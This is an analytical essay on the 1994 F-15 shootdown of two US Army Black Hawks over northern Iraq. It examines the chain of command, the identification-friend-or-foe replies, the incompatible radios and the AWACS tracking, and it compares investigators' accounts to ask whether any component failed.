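# The 1994 Black Hawk friendly-fire shootdown over northern Iraq as a failure without failed components

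## Who was flying over northern Iraq, and what was meant to prevent friendly fire?

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Fifteen were Americans, and the other 11 were Kurds and British, French and Turkish officers. The sky was clear, and both flights were under the control of the same AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks, identifies and directs other aircraft.

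Researchers still study the case because nobody has found a single cause. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe two years of work by accident boards, Army and Air Force teams, reporters, lawyers and congressional staff that failed to find one. An Air Force official put the number of separate mistakes at more than 130, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military's investigations by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor. In his book on the shootdown, Scott Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organizational behavior, traced it to how everyday practice had slowly diverged from written procedure.

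### The operation

In the spring of 1991, just after the Gulf War, a revolt against the Iraqi government collapsed and hundreds of thousands of Kurds fled into the hills of northern Iraq. In April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 688, which demanded that Iraq stop repressing the Kurds and asked member states to help them. Units from the United States and 12 other countries began a relief effort called Operation Provide Comfort.

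The coalition set up two zones in northern Iraq, one inside the other. The larger was a no-fly zone covering all Iraqi airspace north of the 36th parallel. Iraqi aircraft could not enter it, and American, British, French and Turkish aircraft patrolled it. The smaller was a security zone for the Kurds, which no Iraqi forces could enter. The rules for helicopters changed at the edge of the security zone. Zakhu, a village just over the border from Turkey, was inside the security zone. Irbil, where the Black Hawks were heading on 14 April, was outside it but deep in the no-fly zone.

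By 1994 the operation was mostly in the air, since the coalition had withdrawn much of its ground force in late 1991 and added air power. In a letter that GAO quotes, General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the operation's aircraft had flown over 50,000 hours in more than 1,000 days without a major accident.

### The aircraft and their crews

Fighters did most of the flying. A day's "mission package" could include 30 to 40 of them, along with tankers and other support aircraft, flying over a window of six to eight hours. Planners picked the window at random so that nobody could predict it. F-15s went in first to "sanitize" the no-fly zone, which meant searching it by radar for hostile aircraft, and then circled to protect the aircraft that followed. In a pair of F-15s, the wingman took orders from the lead pilot.

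The Black Hawks belonged to Eagle Flight, a small Army detachment that served the Military Coordination Center, a liaison office at Zakhu that dealt with Kurdish leaders, relief agencies and the Iraqi military. On most days the helicopters carried staff and supplies from Diyarbakir in Turkey to Zakhu. Sometimes they flew on to Kurdish villages, both to check on conditions and to be seen. In a chapter on the shootdown in *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson contrasts the Army crews with the Air Force, whose planners organized missions weeks or months ahead and kept to rigid schedules. The Army crews responded to whatever came up, prided themselves on it, and often learned their exact destinations only at a briefing in Zakhu.

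The AWACS was a modified Boeing 707 with a radar dome on top and 14 display consoles in the cabin. It took off about two hours before the fighters and flew an orbit in Turkish airspace slightly north of the no-fly zone. It carried a mission crew of about 19, plus the flight crew. Five of the posts listed below belonged to the mission crew. The Airborne Command Element flew with them but reported to the air commander.

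| Post | Task |
|---|---|
| Mission crew commander | Had overall responsibility for the AWACS mission |
| Senior director | Supervised the controllers |
| Air surveillance officer | Supervised the technicians who identified and followed unknown aircraft |
| Enroute controller | Directed friendly aircraft on their way to and from the no-fly zone |
| Zone controller | Directed friendly aircraft inside the no-fly zone and warned them of threats |
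| Airborne Command Element | Represented the air commander and could stop an engagement |

The last entry was disputed. The Air Force's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (the Board), which reported on 27 May 1994, cited a former air commander's testimony that the Airborne Command Element "had no decision-making authority". GAO judged this wrong, and the evidence supports GAO. The director of operations, who ran the daily flying, testified that he had delegated urgent decisions to the officers in this post. A week before the shootdown, one of them had ordered F-15s to break off an intercept, and his superiors had backed him.

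AWACS crews came to Turkey for about thirty days at a time. Operating practices over Iraq could change between their visits, so the operation kept instructors in Turkey permanently to fly with each new crew on its first mission. The crew flying on 14 April was new and on its first mission.

### Two chains of command

Fighters and helicopters shared the airspace, but their chains of command met only near the top, in the Combined Task Force. This headquarters ran the operation from Incirlik Air Base in Turkey, under American and Turkish co-commanders, on behalf of the US Commander in Chief, Europe. On the Air Force side, orders passed from the task force to an air component commander, then to his director of operations, a Mission Director on the ground at Incirlik, the Airborne Command Element and finally the fighter pilots. On the Army side, they passed from the task force to the commander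 of the Military Coordination Center and then to the Black Hawk crews.

The only link between the Army and Air Force chains of command was the air component commander's "tactical control" of every aircraft in the no-fly zone, including helicopters, which meant that he could direct their movements on a mission. He had "operational control", the broader authority to assign tasks and set objectives, over only the Air Force's aircraft. In effect, the Army decided where the Black Hawks went and why, while the Air Force was responsible for coordinating their flights with other air traffic.

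Distance made this harder. The fighter squadrons, air staff and task force headquarters were at Incirlik, while the Army crews were at Diyarbakir and Zakhu. Messages between them went through a joint operations center that had no Army liaison officer, though it could ask for one. This fits research on industrial plants, cited by Leveson, showing that two groups find it harder to communicate when more layers of management separate them from their common boss.

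### The safeguards, in the order they should have worked

Friendly fire had been common in the 1991 war against Iraq, and commanders had put a series of safeguards in place to prevent it, "some human, some procedural, some technical", as Shalikashvili wrote.

The first safeguard was a set of documents, and anyone who had read them all should have known which friendly aircraft to expect and when. The Airspace Control Order set out the standing rules for every crew in the operation. The Air Tasking Order, which planners published late each morning for the following day, listed flights, times, radio frequencies and identification codes. Pilots also flew with a flowsheet on a kneeboard that showed the day's flights as a timeline. For the Black Hawks, however, the Air Tasking Order gave only call signs and a general route. It listed their times "as required" because their schedules were so uncertain.

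The next safeguard was the fighter sweep. Under the Airspace Control Order, no other aircraft could enter the no-fly zone until fighters had searched it, so any aircraft the F-15s met on their way in should not have been friendly. But a task force policy of September 1993 exempted the helicopters, letting them fly in the security zone without AWACS or fighter cover, and beyond it as long as an AWACS was covering them. Nobody had told the F-15 pilots about this, and they relied on the written rule.

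AWACS tracking should have closed that gap. When a friendly aircraft crossed into the no-fly zone, the enroute controller was supposed to hand it over to the zone controller, who would then know about everyone inside. The Board found that other crews normally learned the helicopters' routes and times only through the AWACS, whose controllers passed on the Black Hawk pilots' radio reports. Tracking was therefore close to being the only source of information about the helicopters, rather than a backup to the schedule. Altitude rules also gave some separation, with fighters above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400.

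Radio gave crews a way to settle doubts by voice. The Airspace Control Order assigned special frequencies for use inside the no-fly zone so that crews there could hear each other. The F-15s had newer radios that hopped between frequencies to defeat jamming. Their pilots were supposed to switch to an ordinary mode when certain listed aircraft without such radios were flying, but the list did not include the Black Hawk.

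If a contact was still unknown, the fighter pilot could query it electronically. Identification friend or foe, or IFF, works by question and answer. The fighter's interrogator transmits a signal toward the target. A transponder on the target receives it and sends back a coded reply. The fighter's equipment then checks the reply and, if it is valid, puts a symbol on the pilot's display. Crews in the no-fly zone used three kinds of signal:

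- Mode I was a general code, with 32 possible settings, that friendly aircraft had in common. The operation used two of them, and on 14 April these were 42 outside the no-fly zone and 52 inside it, so a pilot had to change the setting at the border.
- Mode II was specific to each aircraft, with 4,096 possible settings. The Air Tasking Order listed them.
- Mode IV was encrypted. Both aircraft needed compatible codes in their cryptographic equipment, which ground crews loaded before takeoff, or no friendly reply would appear. It gave the most confidence that a target was friendly.

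Accounts differ on which modes were the primary means of identification. According to GAO, the Airspace Control Order specified Modes II and IV. Leveson gives Modes I and IV, which the F-15 lead pilot also specified in his briefing on the day of the shootdown. GAO reviewed the order itself, so its version is probably more reliable.

A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft may fail to give one because it has the wrong code, a faulty transponder or a mountain in the way, so silence is poor evidence that a target is hostile. Investigators never fully explained the replies the F-15s did and did not get on 14 April. One squadron commander in the operation testified that he had warned the fighter squadrons every week that a helicopter on their radar was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations, and that "It is better to miss a shot than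 be wrong."

The rules of engagement, which set the conditions for opening fire, also required the pilot to identify the target by eye. The Black Hawks carried American flags on their doors, nose, belly and external fuel tanks. The text of the rules is secret, but Leveson reconstructs much of it from testimony and other accounts. These were peacetime rules, deliberately cautious because so many nations were flying in the area. Even after identifying an aircraft's type and nationality, the pilot had to consider whether it might be lost, in distress, on a medical flight or flown by a defector.

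Finally, the Airspace Control Order required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, or to the AWACS crew if that officer was unavailable. Officials told GAO that the order was meant to slow an engagement down and give the air staff time to check.

The schedule, the sweep and the AWACS picture could protect a helicopter only if someone had told the fighter pilots, or the controllers talking to them, where Army helicopters were flying that day.

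### Component failure and interaction failure

If someone runs a kettle and an electric heater on the same kitchen circuit, the breaker may trip and cut the power even though the kettle, the heater and the breaker all work as designed. This is an interaction failure, in which each part meets its own specification but the combination still goes wrong. A new kettle would fix a component failure such as a burned-out heating element, but it wouldn't stop the breaker from tripping.

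People can be parts of such a system too. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an onboard collision-avoidance system and a ground controller gave conflicting instructions. One pilot followed the onboard system and the other followed the controller. Leveson notes that they would have avoided the collision if both had followed the same source, whichever it was.

Real accidents often combine component failures with poor coordination. Leveson also describes a steel plant where a signal was meant to show transport workers the state of the blast furnace. The signal broke, which was a component failure, but it stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. Inspecting the signal would not have revealed that.

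Calling the 1994 shootdown a failure without failed components is nearly right for the equipment. Leveson and colleagues write that all the physical components worked as intended, "except perhaps for the IFF system". The description is much more contestable for the people. A pilot who mistakes an American helicopter for an Iraqi one has failed at his task on any ordinary reading, and an Air Force task force listed that misidentification as one of two breakdowns in individual performance. The other was the AWACS crew's failure to provide an accurate picture of the airspace. The description is defensible only in the narrower sense that no single broken part or person's lapse is enough to explain the deaths without the surrounding conditions.

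## What happened on the morning of 14 April 1994?

The missiles hit at about 11:30 a.m. Iraqi time, eight minutes after the lead F-15 pilot first reported the helicopters to the AWACS as an unknown radar contact. The Board reconstructed the morning from interviews and tapes made aboard the AWACS, and the broad order of events is not seriously disputed. What the F-15 pilots saw on their displays is less certain. Leveson and colleagues point out that the lead pilot forgot to switch on his cockpit tape and did not make the required radio call asking his wingman to start his. The remaining evidence of what they saw is their testimony, which they gave while under investigation for negligent homicide.

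Published accounts use different time zones. Times here are in Iraqi local time, as in the summary of the Board's report by Stars and Stripes (1994), the US military newspaper. The Board's own timeline runs four hours earlier, evidently on Greenwich Mean Time, and puts the shots at 0730, which was 11:30 in Iraq and 10:30 in Turkey.

| Iraqi time | Black Hawks | F-15s | AWACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:54 | Left Zakhu and radioed their route on the enroute frequency | In the air, with no helicopters on their flowsheet | Enroute controller answered and resumed tracking |
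| 11:12 | Entered the mountains | Not yet in Iraq | Lost the helicopters' radar and IFF returns |
| 11:15 | Still on the enroute frequency | Heard from the Airborne Command Element that nothing had changed | Still showed a computed symbol for the helicopters |
| 11:20–11:21 | Could not hear the fighters | Entered the no-fly zone and changed frequency | Dropped the helicopters' symbol |
| 11:22 | Could not hear the fighters | Had a radar contact at 40 nautical miles | Saw nothing there and answered "clean there" |
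| 11:25 | Could not hear the fighters | Had the contact at 20 nautical miles | Was receiving friendly IFF replies but answered "hits there" |
| 11:28 | May or may not have seen the jets | Saw two helicopters, which the lead pilot called Iraqi | Heard the call and acknowledged it |

### The helicopters cross into Iraq

The AWACS took off from Incirlik at 08:36, and its crew declared it on station at 09:45. The Black Hawks had left Diyarbakir at 09:22. When their radar returns appeared, the AWACS surveillance section gave them a friendly symbol with an H for helicopter. At 10:16 the crew set the H to show on the senior director's screen whenever the AWACS detected the helicopters' Mode I reply, code 42. The H kept appearing over Iraq only because the pilots had not changed to code 52 at the border.

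According to the Board's timeline, the Black Hawk pilots called the AWACS at 10:21 to report entering the no-fly zone. The enroute controller answered and labeled their track "EE01", for Eagle Flight. They landed at Zakhu three minutes later, and their radar returns faded from the screens as expected. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, by Major Dawn Eflein, puts the call at 10:12 and the landing six minutes later, but the discrepancy doesn't affect what followed.

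At this point the AWACS crew knew where the helicopters were. They had established that at least two of the helicopters' IFF channels worked, according to The Virginian-Pilot (1994). Nobody aboard the AWACS told the pilots to change their code or their radio frequency, and Army crews customarily kept both the same when they crossed into Iraq. Another pilot from the unit testified that he assumed the AWACS crew would tell him if it wanted him to change frequency.

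The F-15s took off at 10:35, with a captain as lead pilot and the squadron's commander as his wingman. Stars and Stripes reported that their morning briefing had covered Iraqi aircraft movements, mobile missile sites and the political situation in Rwanda, but nobody mentioned that Black Hawks would be in the no-fly zone. Eflein explains that whoever condensed the Air Tasking Order into the flowsheets on the pilots' knees had left out its vague line about helicopters because it contained nothing a pilot could use.

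A minute after the fighters took off, the enroute controller checked their Mode IV replies, a standard check on aircraft bound for Iraq. Eflein found no evidence that anyone on the AWACS did this check on the Black Hawks, and many AWACS crew members did not think it was required for helicopters.

### From "Whiskey" to "Lima"

The Black Hawks left Zakhu at 10:54. Their passengers included the outgoing American commander of the Military Coordination Center, his replacement and their Turkish co-commander. The trip was to introduce the new commander to Kurdish and United Nations representatives in Irbil and a nearby town. The pilots radioed that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", the code words for Zakhu and Irbil. The enroute controller acknowledged the call and restarted the EE01 track, and a minute later the H was showing regularly on the senior director's screen.

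But the AWACS crew did not know what "Lima" stood for, and according to the Board's report they did not look it up. They could see the helicopters and had heard the name of the destination, but they did not know how far into Iraq the flight was going.

At 11:05 the F-15s checked in with the AWACS, also on the enroute frequency. Nobody told the fighter pilots about the helicopters. The two flights nominally shared that frequency until the fighters switched frequencies at the edge of the no-fly zone, but the Board's timeline lists no contact between them.

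At 11:11 or 11:12 (the summaries differ), the Black Hawks flew low into a mountain valley, and the AWACS lost both their radar returns and their IFF replies. The H disappeared from the senior director's screen, but the track symbol remained, and the computer kept moving it at the helicopters' last known speed and heading. For about the next nine minutes, anyone who looked at the screen could still see a friendly track over northern Iraq, displayed at an extrapolated position.

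At 11:13 one member of the crew, the air surveillance officer, put a large "attention arrow" on the senior director's screen at the point where the helicopters had last appeared. The arrow came with a blinking light on the console, but the senior director did not acknowledge it. Both switched off automatically after 60 seconds. The air surveillance officer then adjusted the radar to pick up slower targets.

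At 11:15, the lead F-15 pilot checked in with the Airborne Command Element, as the Airspace Control Order required before fighters entered the no-fly zone. The Command Element replied "negative words", meaning it had nothing to add to the morning's briefing. The helicopters had first entered Iraq almost an hour earlier, and their symbol was still on the AWACS screens.

The fighter pilots crossed into the no-fly zone at 11:20 and reported their arrival to the zone controller. They had changed their Mode I code to 52 and switched their radios to the zone frequency, on which the Black Hawk pilots could not hear them. A minute later the AWACS crew, apparently believing that the helicopters had landed again, dropped the EE01 symbol, which left nothing on the screens to mark the helicopters.

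Leveson and colleagues' short narrative describes the helicopters fading from the radar as the fighters entered the no-fly zone. The Board's timeline puts eight or nine minutes between the two events, and both newspaper summaries agree with it. That gap gave the crew several minutes to notice the loss and warn the fighters before they arrived.

### "Clean there" and "hits there"

At 11:22 the lead pilot reported a radar contact 40 nautical miles away, flying low and slow and heading roughly east at about 130 knots. It was 52 nautical miles north of the 36th parallel, the southern edge of the no-fly zone, and would have needed 24 minutes to leave the zone even if it had turned due south. The zone controller answered "Clean there," meaning he had nothing on his screen at that position.

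Both F-15 pilots queried the contact's IFF. The lead pilot got no reply in Mode I and a brief friendly reply in Mode IV, the encrypted signal. He kept querying for another four or five seconds, saw no further reply and continued the intercept.

His accounts of that Mode IV reply changed. On the day of the shootdown, according to GAO, he said the first check had been negative in Mode I and positive in Mode IV. Nine days later he told the Board that the positive reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an "anomaly" in his equipment. Both statements could be true, but the earlier one, at least as GAO reports it, lacks the detail that makes the reply easy to dismiss.

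The sources also disagree about when he saw the momentary friendly reply. Stars and Stripes puts it before the first call to the AWACS, while Leveson and colleagues write that he tried Mode IV only after hearing "clean there". If the newspaper's order is right, he had already seen the reply when he reported the contact as unidentified.

The number of queries is uncertain. The lead pilot described four to the Board, but its report included only three. The Board's president told GAO that it was hard to know how many there had been because the pilot's statement differed from his later testimony.

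The evidence from the AWACS is much firmer, because its equipment recorded what it received. At 11:23, about seven minutes before the shootdown, the helicopters' Mode I and Mode II replies began to reappear in the area the lead pilot had just reported. They were intermittent at first, grew more frequent over the next three minutes, and then continued without a break for two minutes. The H also reappeared on the senior director's screen. GAO notes that the AWACS was receiving these friendly replies while the F-15s reportedly received none.

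The tape records the signals that reached the aircraft, but it does not show who was watching the screen. A controller with several tracks to watch may not have noticed a symbol that came and went.

At 11:25, with the contact 20 nautical miles ahead, the lead pilot called again, and the controller answered "hits there". In the controllers' vocabulary a "hit" was a radar return and a "paint" was an IFF reply, so "hits there" confirmed that something was flying at that spot, but not whose it was. "Paints there" would have meant that the contact was answering as a friendly aircraft. Eflein writes only that the controller "may actually have had" IFF returns on his screen, but the Board found, according to Stars and Stripes' summary of its report, that replays of the tapes clearly showed IFF replies at the reported position. A minute later those replies were continuous, while the radar returns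 still came and went.

The sources also disagree about which controller gave this answer. Leveson and colleagues name the enroute controller, while the Board's timeline, Eflein and Stars and Stripes name the zone controller, who was handling the fighters. The difference matters because the two men, seated a few consoles apart on the same aircraft, had heard different things. The enroute controller had spoken to the Black Hawks and was mainly listening to the enroute frequency. The zone controller was mainly listening to the fighters and, in Eflein's account, had not heard the helicopters' calls at all.

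At about 11:27, roughly three minutes before the shootdown, the enroute controller placed a symbol meaning "unknown, pending, unevaluated" near the helicopters' returns and tried to identify them electronically. Nobody warned the fighters to wait.

### The identification passes

The lead pilot was five nautical miles away when he saw a single helicopter flying very low in a valley. The Black Hawks were 120 to 200 feet above the ground. He dropped below the tops of the surrounding hills and flew past at about 450 knots, or about 760 feet per second. He reported passing 1,000 feet to the left of the helicopter and 500 feet above it, and later told GAO that he looked at it for "between 3 and 4 seconds". As he climbed away, he noticed another helicopter behind the first.

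At 11:28 he radioed "Tally two Hinds," meaning that he had two Hinds in sight. The Hind is a Soviet-designed attack helicopter that Iraq flew. He had a booklet of aircraft pictures in the cockpit and, by his account, had checked the silhouettes against it. The Black Hawks' external fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds, which carry weapons on stub wings in a similar position.

The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman flew past about 2,000 feet to the right of the trailing helicopter, looked for two or three seconds and called "Tally two". The lead pilot took this to mean two Hinds. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

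Accounts differ on whether the wingman believed the helicopters were Hinds. Stars and Stripes reported that he was unsure, whereas Eflein writes that he believed they were, having seen nothing to make him doubt the lead pilot. The two accounts are consistent if he had made no identification of his own and accepted the one he had heard. He told GAO, "We should have taken another pass," but added that he had been comfortable with the decision at the time. The Board concluded that neither pilot was likely to have made out the helicopters' markings at the speeds, heights and distances they flew.

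On the AWACS, the zone controller answered "Copy Hinds", which acknowledged the message without confirming it. He was also losing any view he'd had of the helicopters. In the Board's timeline, their returns faded at 11:28. According to the Board's report, as GAO cites it, the helicopters' and fighters' returns were instead too close together on the screens during the last two minutes for the crew to tell them apart. Either way, the AWACS displays were of little use from then on. In the two minutes before, they had shown the clearest evidence that the helicopters were friendly.

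The Airborne Command Element knew about the intercept. He testified that he started working on a plan when he heard the lead pilot identify the helicopters, because he was worried about an Iraqi trap. He did not step in because he did not think the pilots had committed to attacking, and the speed of what followed surprised him. The Board found no sign that he, the senior director or the mission crew commander made any radio calls during the intercept or gave the controllers any guidance.

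None of the Black Hawk crew members survived, so what they knew in those minutes is guesswork. They may have seen or heard two jets go by, but they could not hear the jets' pilots calling them Hinds.

### The shots

The F-15s climbed and circled behind the helicopters. At 11:29 the lead pilot told the AWACS that he was "engaged" and told his wingman to "arm hot", or get his missiles ready. He would fire on the trailing helicopter and his wingman on the leading one. According to Eflein, the AWACS crew could not tell from the word "engaged" whether the fighters were attacking or defending themselves.

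At 11:30 the lead pilot made one last Mode I query and got no reply. He fired a radar-guided missile from about four nautical miles, and it hit the trailing Black Hawk seven seconds later. Kurdish witnesses saw the other helicopter swerve left and right and then bank steeply toward a narrow valley, which suggests its crew had realized they were under attack. The wingman destroyed that helicopter with a heat-seeking missile fired from about 9,000 feet.

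The fighters flew over the wreckage twice and saw no survivors. The AWACS crew, still in the air, received no word that anything was wrong until someone on the ground asked about two missing Black Hawks. That call came 45 minutes after the shots according to The Virginian-Pilot, or an hour after according to Stars and Stripes. It took several more hours to confirm what had happened, and by then the F-15 pilots had long since returned to Incirlik.

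## Did any equipment fail?

The AWACS recorded several minutes of friendly IFF replies from the Black Hawks, but the F-15 pilots reported only one, which lasted about a second. The helicopters were transmitting at least some replies, so either the replies did not reach the fighters, the fighters' equipment did not display them, or the pilots did not notice them. An equipment fault is one of several possible explanations, and the Board looked for such a fault.

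### Mode I and the wrong code

The Black Hawks were still sending Mode I code 42 inside the no-fly zone, where the fighters had switched to 52. The Board's president, an Air Force major general, treated this mismatch as the full explanation for the missing Mode I reply. In his formal opinion, which GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident* reproduces, he wrote that the helicopter crews apparently did not know the correct code, so the F-15s received no response. On this account, no equipment failed, because the transponders and interrogators worked as their crews had set them.

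An Air Force task force later reviewed the identification equipment and found a problem with this account. On some settings, an F-15's interrogator displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, not just replies with one particular code. According to the pilots' testimony, their equipment was on such settings for several of their queries. If they remembered correctly, code 42 should have appeared on their displays just as code 52 would have. GAO agreed with the task force and called the Board president's conclusion erroneous, a judgment it repeated in testimony to Congress in June 1998.

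The query that the Board left out of its report makes the mismatch explanation look even weaker. It used the same setting as one of the three listed queries, and that setting should have shown any reply. It also had a better chance of success, because the lead pilot was closer to the helicopters by then and the AWACS was receiving their Mode I and Mode II replies increasingly often. The Board's president told GAO that the report included the queries the Board was certain about. That rule is defensible, but it excluded the query that was hardest to reconcile with his explanation.

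The wrong Mode I code does not affect Mode II. The Board found that the helicopters were sending the Mode II codes listed for them in that day's Air Tasking Order. With the settings the pilots described, their displays should therefore have shown replies in two modes, but the pilots reported neither.

GAO reports that the primary modes were II and IV, but Leveson's chapter on the shootdown, *A Friendly Fire Accident*, gives them as I and IV. The difference matters here because, if GAO is right, the helicopters were sending the correct code in one of the two primary modes, and the AWACS was receiving it. Their wrong setting would then have been in a mode that the Airspace Control Order treated as secondary, though the lead pilot had chosen that mode in his briefing.

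None of this shows that the F-15s' equipment was faulty. The task force's finding depends on the pilots' memory of their settings, and no recording of the lead pilot's display exists to check it against. If he had set his interrogator to accept only code 52, the mismatch would explain the missing Mode I replies. It may well explain some of them, such as the one to his last query before he fired, when he was about four nautical miles away and terrain was unlikely to be in the way. GAO described the Air Force's analysis as inconclusive on why the pilots saw no reply. The analysis did establish that the wrong code cannot explain every missing reply if the pilots described their queries accurately.

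### Mode IV and the one-second reply

The encrypted Mode IV signal is harder to explain, since nobody has shown that anyone set it wrongly. According to the Board president's opinion, the lead pilot queried Mode IV three times. He got "a momentary friendly response" the first time and nothing the other two times. The wingman tried once and also got nothing. The Board president wrote that the reason "cannot be established" and listed five possible factors, any of which might have combined with the others.

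One possible explanation is that both pilots selected the wrong interrogation mode. That would explain the missing replies, but it is hard to reconcile with the first reply the lead pilot received, and it requires two pilots in separate aircraft to have made the same mistake.

Another possible explanation is that ground crews had loaded the wrong codes into both helicopters. The commander of the US Army in Europe objected, writing that nothing in the Board's report supported this and that the Army crews were clearly not at fault. His superior, the US Commander in Chief, Europe, agreed. The suggestion stayed in the opinion, but the Board's report went forward with the Army commander's objection attached. If the one-second reply was genuine, at least one of the two helicopters had the right code, which also supports the Army's position.

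The opinion also suggests that the helicopters garbled each other's replies because they were flying close together and using the same code, or that mountains intermittently blocked the line of sight. These are the most natural explanations for a reply that appears for a second and then vanishes, and neither requires broken equipment. But neither fits perfectly, because the fighters were tracking the helicopters by radar, which also needs a clear line of sight, and the AWACS was soon receiving uninterrupted replies from the same pair of helicopters. However, the AWACS had a different view into the valley. Its tapes also recorded replies in Modes I and II, so they are not evidence that Mode IV was working.

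The remaining possibility is that both F-15s' interrogators processed the helicopters' signals incorrectly. This would be a component failure in the plainest sense.

The AWACS crew apparently skipped a routine Mode IV check of the Black Hawks that could have narrowed the possible causes. A good reply when the helicopters first crossed the border would have shown that their codes were right and that at least one transponder was answering in Mode IV. Without that reply, investigators had to rely on wreckage and testimony.

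### What the tests found

The Board took testimony from the lead pilot, the wingman, and pilots who had flown the same two F-15s immediately before and after the shootdown. All of them said they had no trouble with the IFF equipment and had successfully queried other aircraft in Modes I and IV. A few days after the shootdown, the Board had the interrogators tested. It then removed them and sent them to two Air Force laboratories, which took them apart without recalibrating them. A Defense Department laboratory examined the one helicopter transponder that had partly survived.

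| Equipment | What the tests showed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lead F-15's interrogator | It could query and display Modes I, II and IV, and the laboratory found no relevant fault | Whether a fault had come and gone in flight |
| Wingman's interrogator | It could query all three modes and display Modes I and II, but it could not display Mode IV signals from the test equipment; the laboratory found no relevant fault | Why it failed that test, and whether it had the same trouble on 14 April |
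| One helicopter's transponder | Nothing, because the missile, crash or fire had destroyed it | Whether it was working at all |
| The other helicopter's transponder | It was switched on at the time | Whether it was fully working |

The wingman's interrogator is the closest to a broken part in the identification equipment. If it could not display Mode IV on 14 April, his one Mode IV query would have come up blank whatever the helicopters sent, and the flight would have had only one check on the most trusted signal instead of the two independent checks it seemed to have. But the evidence is mixed. Pilots testified that the same aircraft had shown Mode IV replies on other flights, and the laboratory found nothing wrong that would have mattered. The fault may have been intermittent, or the problem may have been between the interrogator and the test equipment. A fault in the wingman's interrogator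 can't explain what the lead pilot saw, because the lead pilot's interrogator was a separate unit and passed.

The lead pilot's own explanation was an equipment "anomaly", but the tests found no sign of one. If his interrogator was working, the most likely explanation is that a Black Hawk did answer him and he then lost the signal. A temporary fault remains possible, but a fault seems more likely to lose a valid encrypted reply than to produce one.

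Investigators also flew reenactments using the same F-15s and different Black Hawks. According to Leveson, neither these nor the teardowns explained why the interrogators had not received a proper Mode IV response. Using different helicopters was a serious limitation, because the reenactments could not reproduce a fault in one of the original transponders. The ground tests were also limited, because they checked the interrogators several days later with a test signal, and such a test can easily miss a fault that lasts a few minutes in flight.

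The physical evidence that the IFF worked is therefore weaker than the clean laboratory reports might suggest. It is fairly good for the lead F-15, contradictory for the wingman's, and almost nonexistent for the helicopters in Mode IV.

### Radios that worked but could not connect

Investigators reported no fault in the radios on either side, but the Black Hawk and F-15 crews had no way to speak to each other in the air.

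The simplest reason the Black Hawks did not hear the fighters is that the helicopters had stayed on the enroute frequency. The Board president's opinion gives only this reason, which suggests that the Army pilots could have solved the problem by changing channels.

The Black Hawk crews could not have heard the F-15 pilots' radio conversation, because the pilots preferred to use HAVE QUICK II, a system that changes frequency many times a second. A radio can pick up the conversation only if it is synchronized to follow the same pattern of changes. Leveson reports that one of the two Black Hawks carried an older version, HAVE QUICK I, which was incompatible with the fighters' radios.

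The other Black Hawk had the right type of radio, HAVE QUICK II, but lacked the cryptographic support needed to synchronize it with the rest of the operation. The air component had refused to provide that support to any of the Army helicopters because not all of them had the newer system.

The F-15s could have avoided this problem by using their radios' ordinary, non-hopping mode, but the Black Hawk was missing from the Airspace Control Order's list of aircraft that required it. The F-15 pilots could follow the order exactly and still not be heard by Army helicopter crews.

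Mountains also often blocked the Black Hawks' ordinary radios, because the helicopters flew low in narrow valleys to hide from Iraqi air-defense radar. The crews carried satellite radios for this reason, but these were for contacting the Military Coordination Center, and a crew had to land to use one.

To hear the fighters, the Black Hawk crews needed a shared frequency, a shared transmission mode and a clear enough path through the terrain. Changing frequency at the border would not have let the Army pilots hear the fighters' frequency-hopping transmissions, and they would have missed plain-mode transmissions too if they had stayed on the wrong frequency. Leveson points out that someone who wants to assign blame can call the wrong frequency irrelevant, since the crews couldn't have talked anyway, but someone who wants to prevent the next accident has to fix both problems.

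This is the clearest interaction failure in the equipment. Each radio could have passed a test on its own. The problem came from the combination of two services' radios, a refusal to share codes and a list that left out an aircraft. The failure probably mattered, because on a working common channel the Black Hawk crews might have heard the lead pilot describe an unidentified contact at their own position, heading and speed about eight minutes before he fired.

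### The broken AWACS console

One component did break that morning. During the AWACS's first orbit, technicians found that the enroute controller's radar console was not working. Leveson takes this from Snook, who adds that such faults were fairly common and that the aircraft had spare crew positions to allow for them. The controller moved to a spare console behind the senior director.

The console failure was a minor hardware problem. The designers had expected consoles to fail, and the spare position worked as intended. The AWACS still received the helicopters' signals when terrain allowed. If the fault contributed to the shootdown, it did so by changing who sat next to whom, and Snook and Leveson disagree about how much that mattered. GAO's review does not mention the console.

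The rest of the AWACS display equipment, including the self-canceling attention arrow and the extrapolated track symbol, seems to have worked as its designers intended. Leveson points out that the accident investigation did not analyze how the displays were designed or how they might have contributed to the shootdown. A display that meets its specification can still mislead its user, and a search for broken parts will not find that kind of problem.

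### Is "without failed components" accurate?

The shootdown was not literally a failure without failed components, because a console broke and the wingman's interrogator failed one of its tests. Leveson writes that all the physical components worked, except perhaps the IFF system. Unless she meant only the equipment on the fighters and helicopters, this contradicts her description of the broken console later in the same chapter.

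The weaker claim that no known fault explains the loss does hold up. The console had a working spare, the wingman's interrogator cannot account for the lead pilot's missing replies, and the radios worked as their makers and users had set them up to work. GAO and the Defense Department concluded that correcting the Board's error about Mode I would not have changed the overall finding of its president, who blamed a chain of events from unclear guidance at headquarters to the misidentification.

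But investigators never ruled out a fault in the IFF equipment. A steady friendly reply in Mode IV would very probably have made the lead pilot break off. If a defective transponder or interrogator kept that reply from him, a working part might have saved the 26 people aboard the helicopters. The tests are not enough to support citing the case as an accident in which every part worked.

Even a proven IFF fault would not have been enough to cause the shootdown. A missing reply left the helicopters unidentified but did not show that they were hostile. The pilots would not have shot them down unless the visual identification, the required report to the Airborne Command Element and the AWACS crew's tracking had also failed, and a defective transponder or interrogator cannot explain those failures.

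## Why did Snook conclude that normal behaviour caused the shootdown?

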